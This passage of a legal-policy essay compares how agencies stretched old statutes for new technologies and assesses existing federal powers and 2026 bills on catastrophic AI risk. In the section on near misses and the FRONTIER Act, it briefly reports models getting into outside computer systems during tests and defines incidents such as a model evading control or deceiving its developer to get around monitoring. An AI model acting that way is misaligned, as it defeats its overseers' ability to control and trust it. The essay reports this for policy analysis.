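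HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it can comply with an order like the one in June. That order forced it to switch the models off for everyone, and Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A company that can sort its users by nationality could obey the next order by cutting off only foreign users, which would make such an order easier to issue and to leave in force.

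## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is too recent to have had much lasting effect on the law, but the older cases go back far enough to compare. The years in the table run from an existing agency's first action on the technology to the dedicated statute, or to December 2026 if there is none.

| Case | First agency action | Dedicated statute | Years | What carried over | Channel | Later change |
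|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Purchasing standards, June 1965 | September 1966 | 1 | 16 of the first 22 federal standards, wholly or partly | Congress told officials to start from existing standards | Officials rewrote many, and most categories remain |
| Radio | Separate broadcasting licences, September 1921 | February 1927 | 5 | Broadcast band, ranking of stations | Money that listeners and stations had spent | Most frequencies changed in 1928, but the ranking largely held |
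| Children's online privacy | GeoCities order, August 1998 | October 1998 | Under 1 | Age limit and parental consent, perhaps from industry guidelines | Same officials worked on both | FTC tightened its rules |
| General online privacy | GeoCities order, August 1998 | None | 28 | Notice and choice, in state laws | State lawmakers and company habits | Still the main model |
| Broadband | Basic and enhanced services, 1980 | 1996 | 16 | The distinction, under new names | Legal classification | Broadband changed category four times |
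| Greenhouse gases | Endangerment finding, December 2009 | None | 17 | Nothing | None | EPA withdrew the finding in 2026 |
| Medical devices | Drug reviews of devices, upheld in 1968 | May 1976 | 8 or more | Highest risk class for devices treated as drugs | Text of the statute | Contact lenses moved down in 1994 |
| Medical software | Draft policy, September 1987 | 2016, in part | 29 | Probably the exemption for software that leaves a competent person in charge | Uncertain | FDA loosened its reading in 2026 |
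| Biotechnology | Coordinated Framework, June 1986 | None on safety | 40 | No later safety law to carry anything into | Agency rules | Plant rule replaced in 2020, restored in 2024 |
| AI | Joint statement by four agencies, April 2023 | None that is general | 3 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

The time before a dedicated law depends a good deal on the starting date. Regular broadcasting began in 1920, seven years before the Radio Act, but the Commerce Department did not treat it as a separate kind of licence until late 1921. For medical devices, the interval is 38 years if counted from the 1938 act, but that act already named devices, so this is the gap between two statutes. Courts approved the FDA's use of drug law on devices only eight years before Congress acted. The interval varies most for cars, since the federal safety act came 65 years after New York's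 first registrations but only 14 months after the purchasing standards.

Longer gaps before dedicated law did not consistently leave more behind, although they should have if early arrangements harden because people build on them year after year. The closest copying came after the two shortest gaps, those for cars and children's privacy. The first car regulators, working to a tight deadline, used what was already available. This is closer to convenience than to the rising switching costs that Pierson describes, although it can still leave a category in place for sixty years. Shorter gaps don't consistently leave more behind either, since Congress copied the FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services after 16 years.

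### When a statute comes

Congress has sometimes, but not always, passed a dedicated law after an agency lost in court. It passed the Radio Act within ten months of a judge's ruling for Zenith. EPA's failed attempt to restrict refrigerants also led to a dedicated law, but that took more than three years. Congress has not replaced the main approach to power plants that EPA lost in 2022 or the authority over broadband providers that the FCC lost in 2025.

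After an agency lost in court, Congress seems to have passed a statute when the regulated companies wanted a regulator back. Established radio stations and the refrigerant makers did, but most broadband providers welcomed the FCC's loss. Even for radio, the ruling probably sped up the statute more than it caused it, because the House had passed a bill before the judge ruled.

Disasters are just as unreliable. The Dalkon Shield helped to produce the device law of 1976, but the Therac-25 overdoses produced only a draft policy. A 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, adds an older series from American steamboats:

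- In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety act that year.
- In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. A much stricter act followed 33 days later.
- In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. The next act took six years.

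The worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana*, got the slowest response. According to the note, accidents by then came more from people breaking the law than from gaps in it, so Congress had to fix enforcement. The *Sultana* also exploded within two weeks of Lincoln's murder, which probably took much of the public's attention. The 1852 act came 33 days after that year's wreck, yet it specified boiler materials, pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers. Legislators can hardly have written all that from nothing in that time, so the wreck more likely pushed through a bill already drafted.

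### What survives into the statute

A court defeat or a disaster may explain when Congress acts, but the interests of those who gain from the old arrangement better explain what goes into the law. Radio stations wanted to keep their places on the band, and device makers wanted to keep selling their existing products, and both largely succeeded.

But company support is neither sufficient nor necessary for a regulatory arrangement to survive. The radio industry's fourth conference contributed to a House bill that would have left licensing with the Commerce Department, and the department still lost that power. The seed companies wanted to escape the 1987 plant-pest rule, which is still in force.

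The most direct way for earlier rules to last is for Congress to adopt them wholesale, as it did in 1966 for cars and in 1976 for devices that the FDA had treated as drugs. But the radio band survived without such an instruction because the new commission chose to keep it. When Congress copies a category into a statute, the wording is more likely to last than the regulatory result, as the FCC's reversals on broadband showed.

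### Gridlock, good fit and famous failures

Gridlock could explain much of the table without any path dependence. If Congress seldom passes anything, officials will stretch old statutes and dedicated laws will not pass, but the stretching will not be the reason they don't. This explanation fits the failed privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 well.

Gridlock is less convincing as a general account. Congress passed narrow laws on children's privacy, refrigerants and intimate images during the same deadlocked decades. Cars and medical devices also went without dedicated laws for a long time, mostly before the parties were as polarised as they are now. Gridlock also cannot explain which old rules survive once Congress does act.

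The old category may also have lasted because it was a good one. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that governments should regulate a technology's effects rather than the technology itself, as they regulated railway rates and worker safety but not tracks and switches. This would explain why deception law has spread so easily, since it covers how a company treats its customers, largely regardless of whether the company uses a newspaper or a chatbot. "Plant pest", "drug" and "telecommunications service" describe kinds of things, so people dispute whether each new product fits the category.

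Good fit doesn't explain the plant-pest rule, though, because the Agriculture Department tried three times to replace it. The Brookings advice is also too sweeping, since the steamboat act of 1852 regulated the boilers themselves and, according to the *Washington University Law Review* note, made the industry safer.

The choice of cases is a harder problem because it probably makes repurposing old laws look worse than it is. Historians and lawyers tend to write about regulation that failed or ended up in court, and an agency that applies an old law without trouble leaves them little to study. The virus-resistant papaya is one of the few quiet successes to attract attention.

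Courts can also apply old law to new technologies. When drivers sued Toyota over cars that accelerated by themselves, their expert could not identify a precise software bug, but a federal judge let the litigation go ahead in 2013. An old doctrine proved useful in these cases because it allows courts to presume negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. Nobody has counted how often existing law fails to handle new technologies, so its failure rate cannot be compared with that of dedicated statutes.

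### The case against dedicated statutes

The Toyota example comes from *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), in which the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that dedicated statutes are what entrench bad rules. In Dickinson's view, a new technology already falls under general law, such as negligence, contract, fraud and the FTC's ban on deception. A special statute replaces or adds to that law when legislators know least about the technology. They depend on the largest companies for information, and those companies can afford to comply with rules that their smaller rivals cannot. The technology then changes, but repealing a law faces the same many obstacles as passing one.

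This is only partly a defence of existing agencies, because Dickinson trusts courts more. Dickinson also complains that agencies choose their targets selectively, and that they rely on guidance and informal enforcement because making rules has become so slow.

One of Dickinson's examples is California's 2018 privacy act. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot measure funded by a property developer, and they took some of the wording from lobbyists. Another is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers. After Congress extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet, its ban on exceeding "authorized access" arguably made it a crime for an employee to check personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who misused a licence-plate database.

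The computer-crime act entrenched a mistake, but it is an odd example for Dickinson's argument. The trouble came from broad, undefined wording that judges disagreed about for decades, and Dickinson recommends broad wording applied by judges. Radio supports the argument better, because the 1927 act cut short a judge's attempt to work out rights in frequencies from older law. The 510(k) route for medical devices also supports it.

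A *Washington University Law Review* note describes Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, which required someone to walk with a red flag at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle and limited speeds to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the same rules applied to one-ton motor cars until 1896.

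According to the note, the steamboat act of 1838 failed because it told inspectors to check that boats were safe without defining safety. The Red Flag Act had the opposite problem, since its rules were precise about a machine that was about to change. The note criticises SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for similar precision. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. One projection had the cost of that much computing falling from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027 but could not have lowered the dollar figure, so the law would have covered fewer and fewer models of a given size.

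A rough way to test Dickinson's claim is to ask how long each arrangement lasted before somebody replaced or narrowed it.

| Arrangement under a dedicated statute | Years | Repurposed arrangement | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act of 1838 | 14 | Hoover's broadcasting licences | 5 |
| Steamboat act of 1852 | 19 | EPA's endangerment finding | 16 |
| Nuclear promotion and safety in one agency | 20 | FDA's draft software policy | 18 |
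| Broad reading of the computer-crime act, from 1996 | 25 | FTC privacy enforcement | 28, continuing |
| Red Flag Act | 31 | Plant-pest rule, with a gap from 2020 to 2024 | 39, continuing |
| US food and drug act of 1906 | 32 | | |
| EU definition of modified organisms, to 2028 | 38 | | |

The median is 25 years for the dedicated statutes and 18 for the repurposed arrangements. Adding the FCC's broadband rulings would lower the second median, since the longest-lived of them stood for 13 years. The difference modestly supports Dickinson, but the two ranges overlap almost completely, the longest-lived arrangement overall had no dedicated statute, and a different choice of cases could easily change the result.

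### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is a good test because no existing agency regulated it before Congress passed a dedicated law. That law created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to run the weapons programme, and allowed no private commercial use of the technology. Congress replaced it in 1954, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the new act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC was therefore both promoter and safety regulator for about twenty years, starting in 1954.

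The AEC's promotion of nuclear power affected its safety work from the start. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC let companies begin building reactors before it had settled every safety question, and it granted a permit for an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite its own expert advisers' reservations. In the 1960s it declined to regulate the hot water that plants released into rivers, arguing that the 1954 act covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it that power unless they covered fossil-fuel plants too, because the cost of cooling equipment would have put nuclear plants at a disadvantage. Walker and Wellock, writing as historians at the agency's successor, add that its safety staff often imposed requirements over the industry's protests.

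People suggested separating the AEC's promotional and regulatory roles soon after 1954, but the idea seemed premature. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". Under its new chairman, James Schlesinger, the AEC decided not to appeal, and Schlesinger told the industry to stop expecting the agency to fight its battles. The split came only after the oil embargo of 1973, when President Nixon asked for an agency that could license plants faster. By then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. The law dates from October 1974, and the NRC opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). No reactor disaster forced the change, since the Three Mile Island accident came four years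 later.

The dedicated statute kept a poor design in place, as Dickinson would expect. But Congress rewrote the first act after eight years and broke up the agency twenty years after that, which is faster than the Agriculture Department has managed with its plant-pest rule. The 1954 decision also looks much like repurposing, because Congress gave responsibility for a new civilian industry to an agency built for weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC damaged its credibility on safety by putting its military and promotional duties first. The choice of agency seems to have mattered more than whether Congress made it by statute.

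Some of the promotional role has since come back. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement, as the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy* notes, and the January 2025 version includes a role in enabling nuclear technology. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order issued that May, went further, stating that the mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". A year later, the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

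Devanney, in *conflict of interest yes please*, defends the double role, noting that Japan built some 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each while its safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply. Japan moved the regulator out of that ministry after the Fukushima accident.

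## Catastrophic AI risks: what existing powers reach and what the 2026 bills would make permanent

Early nuclear regulators had to plan for accidents that no commercial reactor had suffered, and officials now face much the same task with frontier AI. Most other agencies in these cases could start from injuries that had already happened, because people were dying in cars and from faulty devices long before Congress acted.

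Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes, or is used to cause, mass casualties, comparable damage or loss of human control. The main bill in Congress on this risk, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute materially by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

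### Learning from disasters that have not happened

Road deaths were common enough for regulators to see which kinds of crash killed people, change a rule and check the next year's figures. Medical journals likewise recorded enough deaths from medical devices for a committee to recommend sorting the devices by risk.

Regulators would not get figures like these from catastrophes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 82 per cent (0.98 to the power of ten). At 10 per cent a year, it would still be 35 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence both for regulators who say the rules are working and for critics who say they are unnecessary.

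This is also a legal problem. NHTSA lost most of its early rulemaking cases in court, partly because judges wanted real-world evidence, but it won recall cases by showing that parts had already failed. A regulator trying to prevent a first catastrophe always has to argue the harder kind of case, because the harm has not happened yet.

Consumer law fits these risks badly too. The FTC can act before an injury happens if the injury is likely, but it must be an injury to consumers. People harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus may never have been the developer's customers. Having to pay afterwards also deters a company less when the damage would exceed what it could pay.

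Regulators can still learn from near misses. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests, and the FRONTIER Act would require more such disclosures. Developers would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, loss of control of a model, or a model that raised the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Officials will probably learn more from these reports about hacking, which leaves logs, than about biological weapons, where a model's help might stay hidden until somebody used the weapon.

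### What existing law could require

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2024, surveyed the laws that officials could use to track and license frontier models without a new statute. It concluded that they could not build a full licensing system this way. The survey deliberately included laws that were unlikely to work, and the table omits the weakest of these.

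| Power | What officials could require | Where it stops | Institute's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training, security and tests, or chips only for companies that meet conditions | Little precedent for permanent reporting in peacetime, and no use of the chip-allocation power since the Cold War | Reasonably likely to be used again |
| Export rules | A licence to send models or know-how abroad | Published software, and possibly free speech | New uses likely soon |
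| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Safety tests before selling abroad, identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Needs a declared emergency with a foreign source, and exempts "information" | Already invoked for cloud customers |
| Federal contracts | Audits or safety procedures before release | Companies that take no federal money | Reasonably likely |
| FTC powers | Safety practices and audits, through settlements | Case by case, and built for consumer protection | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
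| Atomic Energy Act | A permit for models likely to reveal nuclear weapons data | Free speech, and proof of the developer's state of mind | Somewhat unlikely |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | A court order against release | The developer must "knowingly" assist | Unlikely |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closure of computers and data centres in an emergency | Never used | Unlikely |

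The last of these is distantly related to the 1912 radio law, which let the president close stations in wartime. Section 606(c) covers only devices suitable as navigational aids. Computers emit radio waves, so a lawyer could argue that the section applies to a data centre, but the institute doubted that a court would agree.

The institute's forecast was most accurate on export controls. It pointed to "is informed" letters as a way to impose a licence requirement immediately, citing one that the Commerce Department sent Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was of the same kind. The institute expected free speech to be the main legal obstacle because it was thinking of developers who want to publish a model, but the 2026 dispute was about whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

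The export rules generally do not cover software that its developer has made public without restrictions, a limit that the institute described and that has become more awkward since. The rules therefore mainly constrain companies that keep their weights private and can switch a model off, and hardly affect a developer who has already put the weights on the internet, where nobody can recall them.

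The institute's forecast about the Defense Production Act has been less accurate. The act's Section 705 lets the president collect information from industry, and officials had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular sectors. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. President Biden's 2023 order used the section to make developers report continually on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. The institute thought officials were reasonably likely to use the act for AI oversight again, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Voluntary testing agreements have since supplied some of the same information, though developers have no duty to provide it.

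Section 708 of the same act deserves more attention. It protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. The institute noted that fear of antitrust law had kept laboratories from cooperating on safety. After its models came back in June, Anthropic promised to work with competitors on a shared security standard, and the September accord has companies writing common minimum standards. Congress designed section 708 for roughly this kind of agreement.

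The FTC has acted largely as the institute expected, demanding information from AI companies but not trying to license anything. The institute also suggested that the FTC could pursue a laboratory whose model criminals foreseeably misuse, on the theory that the laboratory had supplied the means of deception. That route has narrowed since 2024, because in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which rested on that theory.

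Government purchasing has the best track record of these routes, since the first national car standards grew out of purchasing requirements. The institute thought courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal AI contracts, because courts require only a reasonably close connection between such conditions and economical purchasing. The government could also forbid its contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. In 2026 the best-known use of this leverage was against a company's own limits on its AI, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses.

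Few of these powers cover a developer's internal use of its own model. Export rules concern foreigners, contract conditions concern sellers to the government, and the FTC protects consumers. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models that companies had not yet released. The Defense Production Act comes closest, since the president could in theory order a company to prioritize other work over a dangerous model, but the institute called that use unprecedentedly aggressive.

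### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed one on frontier models on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* still showed it in committee in September. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

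- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it deploys it, and must report serious incidents.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with more than $50 million in revenue, must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year.
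- A developer with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must also hire a verification organisation that the government has licensed. The verifier judges whether the safety measures are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally, and reports at least every six months.

"Good enough" means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FTC also weighs benefits against harm in its unfairness test, but here officials would have to estimate both in advance.

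Section 8 of the bill overlaps almost entirely with the June letter. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect at once but would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to include the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days.

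These terms address most of the criticism of the June letter but leave the Secretary considerable discretion. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, the department would have thirty days to decide, and the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. The June restrictions lasted eighteen days, so under this bill they could have ended before a judge considered their merits.

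The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This would mostly close the route that Commerce took in June, depending on the reason officials gave. Commerce's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. If a later Secretary gave the same reason, a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the actual reason.

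### What it would make hard to change

The bill would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Commerce already houses the government's testing centre, so the department would carry over, though the centre itself might not. The June discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA) would have made the centre the home of the new system, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. On 25 June the House science committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Four weeks later the FRONTIER Act did not mention the centre. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, treats the change as partly a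 matter of naming and doubts that another new office in Commerce would do better.

Even before the June letter, a Senate bill in the previous Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have put an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. The department's expertise is a good reason to choose it, but its main purpose is to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission's history shows that promoting an industry can compromise an agency's judgment of its safety. A test that weighs benefits against risks gives such an agency plenty of discretion.

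The bill's treatment of its own thresholds is a clearer mistake. The Under Secretary must review them every two years, considering advances in algorithms and hardware, but may only raise them. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, which argues for a lower threshold. The sponsors may have wanted to stop coverage spreading to small firms as computing gets cheaper, which is a reasonable aim. But a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would stay outside the law until Congress voted again. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar flaw in its dollar figure.

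The bill would give existing models a much narrower exemption than Congress gave existing medical devices in 1976. A large developer's safety framework must cover all its frontier models, old and new, and emergency orders can reach all of them. Only the public report on each model is limited to new and substantially modified models. Most of the grandfathering could come later, from the rule defining a substantial modification, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. A developer could make a long series of small updates, each too minor to trigger a new report, and end up with a very different model. Chains of predicates grew this way under the 510(k) route for devices.

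The verifier system could also become hard to change. Developers would choose and pay the verifiers, subject to conflict-of-interest rules, and the bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Once these firms existed, they would have a strong interest in keeping the system. None exist yet, and the duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for clients. If no verifier qualified, the duty would never start. Europe's AI Act ran into a similar problem with its standards committees.

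Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking first and hand it over gradually as a private market develops. Its argument that such a market takes time to build fits Europe's experience well.

### State law and the rival proposals

The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. In the July version, the sponsors narrowed the clause to preempt only state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, leaving general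 laws and rules on how people use AI in place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft, now supports the bill, according to Trahan's office.

The summary gives no end date for the narrower clause, so the sponsors seem to have replaced a broad, temporary override with a narrow, permanent one. That is better for most state laws, but worse for anyone who wants states to be able to step in again if the federal system fails.

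| Proposal | Home | Main powers | State law | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary in Commerce | Safety frameworks, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Overrides three areas of frontier-safety law | In frameworks and emergency orders, but no separate report |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Compulsory testing | No override in the published summaries | Information due before release, so mainly new ones |
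| Sunstein's commission | New five-member body | Rules, fines, investigations, emergency orders, perhaps licences | Left open | Left open |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and require companies to submit information about a new system before deploying it, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Officials could demand code, model weights and training data, and companies that refused would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to summaries by PolicySoup and Legisletter. Of the bills, this one comes closest to licensing. The Energy Department runs the nuclear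 weapons laboratories, so it has more experience with secret and dangerous technology than Commerce does.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would give a role to a third department, Homeland Security. The bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, and would let the department order them to do so, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would conflict with this power unless Congress drafted the two bills to fit together.

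Anthropic's own draft bill would make it much harder for the government to stop a model. The company circulated the draft in Congress before Politico published it in October. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and outside evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could no longer use safety grounds to send a letter like the one Anthropic received on a Friday evening in June. Stopping a model that really was dangerous would also take longer, although judges can issue emergency orders within hours. The company said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

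Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, helped stop the 2022 privacy bill over its enforcement provisions. In March she told AI & Tech Brief that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026), and by October she had published a framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework must override state law to avoid a costly patchwork. Preemption also divided supporters of the privacy bills, and it is probably the issue most likely to block a frontier-AI statute.

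### A commission the president can dismiss

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a new agency dedicated to regulating AI. It would have five members, and ideally the president could dismiss them only for cause, which would reduce political pressure on their decisions. Older commissions such as the FTC and the FCC followed roughly this model.

Sunstein writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected that model for almost every agency except the Federal Reserve, so Congress probably cannot create an independent AI commission. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

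The ruling weakens the case for a commission but doesn't eliminate it. Five members would still have to persuade each other and could publish dissents, as the FTC's Republican members did over Rytr. But if the president can replace all five, a commission offers much less protection than it once did against reversals like those broadband went through. Limits written into the statute then matter more, as with the refrigerant cuts Congress scheduled in 2020.

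### Acting now or waiting for the law

One view is that existing agencies should act now because a statute may take years, the harm could be irreversible, and officials learn by doing. The June 2026 executive order took this approach on a small scale. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other offices to set up a clearinghouse that would help companies find and fix software flaws.

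The opposing view is that powers this large should come from Congress. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which catalogued the existing powers, wrote that an administration should almost never create a comprehensive licensing system without involving legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, describes the June restrictions as a de facto licensing scheme and calls for a federal framework. Using an improvised power can also do lasting damage to the cause it serves if a court rejects it. Since *Loper Bright*, a ruling that using a model is not an export would settle the question for every later administration, and the major questions doctrine makes judges wary of large claims of power under old statutes.

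Much depends on whether early action takes the pressure off Congress. Hoover thought his voluntary system did this for radio, and the FTC's work may have done it for privacy. There was little sign of this in 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day Trahan and Representative Don Beyer asked House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The June letter seems to have provoked members more than it satisfied them, and section 8 looks like an attempt to replace it. The voluntary accord of 29 September is more likely to reduce the pressure, because members who dislike regulation can say that the companies have already agreed to audits.

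The FRONTIER Act's requirements would also take time to apply. If the Act were in force on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have to issue the first rules by the end of June, and companies would need their safety frameworks by January 2028. If a verifier were licensed in July 2027, the first compulsory engagement would follow in mid-2028. The government could issue emergency orders immediately, but for a year or more it would rely on voluntary testing to know when one was needed.

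The government should therefore use existing powers to gather information and leave bans to a statute. Testing agreements, incident reports and conditions in federal contracts are easy to reverse and would give the eventual regulator something to start from. Ordering a model to be shut down is different, and the June episode shows the risk of improvising such an order. If a model were plainly dangerous before Congress had acted, officials would understandably use whatever law they had.

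### Expiry dates, reviews and staff

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would set an expiry date, the remedy that Adler and Walker recommend for old statutes. Its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and officials would have to submit a plan for a permanent system, according to LegisTrack. Similarly, Congress gave the Federal Radio Commission its licensing powers for one year in 1927. It extended them twice, made them indefinite in December 1929, and kept the main provisions in the permanent law of 1934. The expiry date gave Congress several chances to reconsider the powers, but they still became permanent.

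Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War with seven titles and has let four of them lapse. It has renewed the other three many times, while repeatedly widening what counts as "national defense". Expiry dates can therefore remove provisions that nobody defends, but they do not stop the scope of the remaining ones from growing.

They also let opponents withhold renewal to win concessions on other issues. Roll Call reports that the long-term renewal of a law letting companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability has stalled, partly because some lawmakers object to the federal cybersecurity agency. If a safety regulator's powers lapsed in such a dispute, catastrophic risks would have less oversight than before, perhaps at a bad moment.

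An expiry date is safest where a lapse restores a working arrangement. If an override of state law expires, California's and New York's laws apply again, and companies have a strong reason to help Congress agree on something better. But nothing comparable would replace an expired power to stop a dangerous model. The June draft's three-year limit on preemption was sensible, and the sponsors could reinstate it without weakening the safety provisions.

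Compulsory review has a poorer record. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the rules on safety frameworks every year. But an agency can know a rule is out of date and still not fix it, as the Agriculture Department did for two decades with its plant-pest rule. Scheduled votes can also leave old rules in place, as when Congress renewed the FDA's device funding in 2012 without changing the 510(k) route. Reviews help most when something happens automatically if nobody acts on them. The bill could, for instance, let the computing threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless the Under Secretary published reasons for keeping it.

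A planned transfer of functions is no more certain to happen. Under the 1927 act, licensing powers were supposed to return to the Commerce Department, but they never did. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that checking begin in government, and it could easily stay there, which may be no bad thing when the risks are catastrophic.

Moving existing staff into a new agency has worked better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after Congress voted to create it, because it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff. The staff who have tested frontier models for the government are at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has been losing senior officials. A short clause could move those who remain, along with their agreements with developers, into the new office, but the July bill does not have one.
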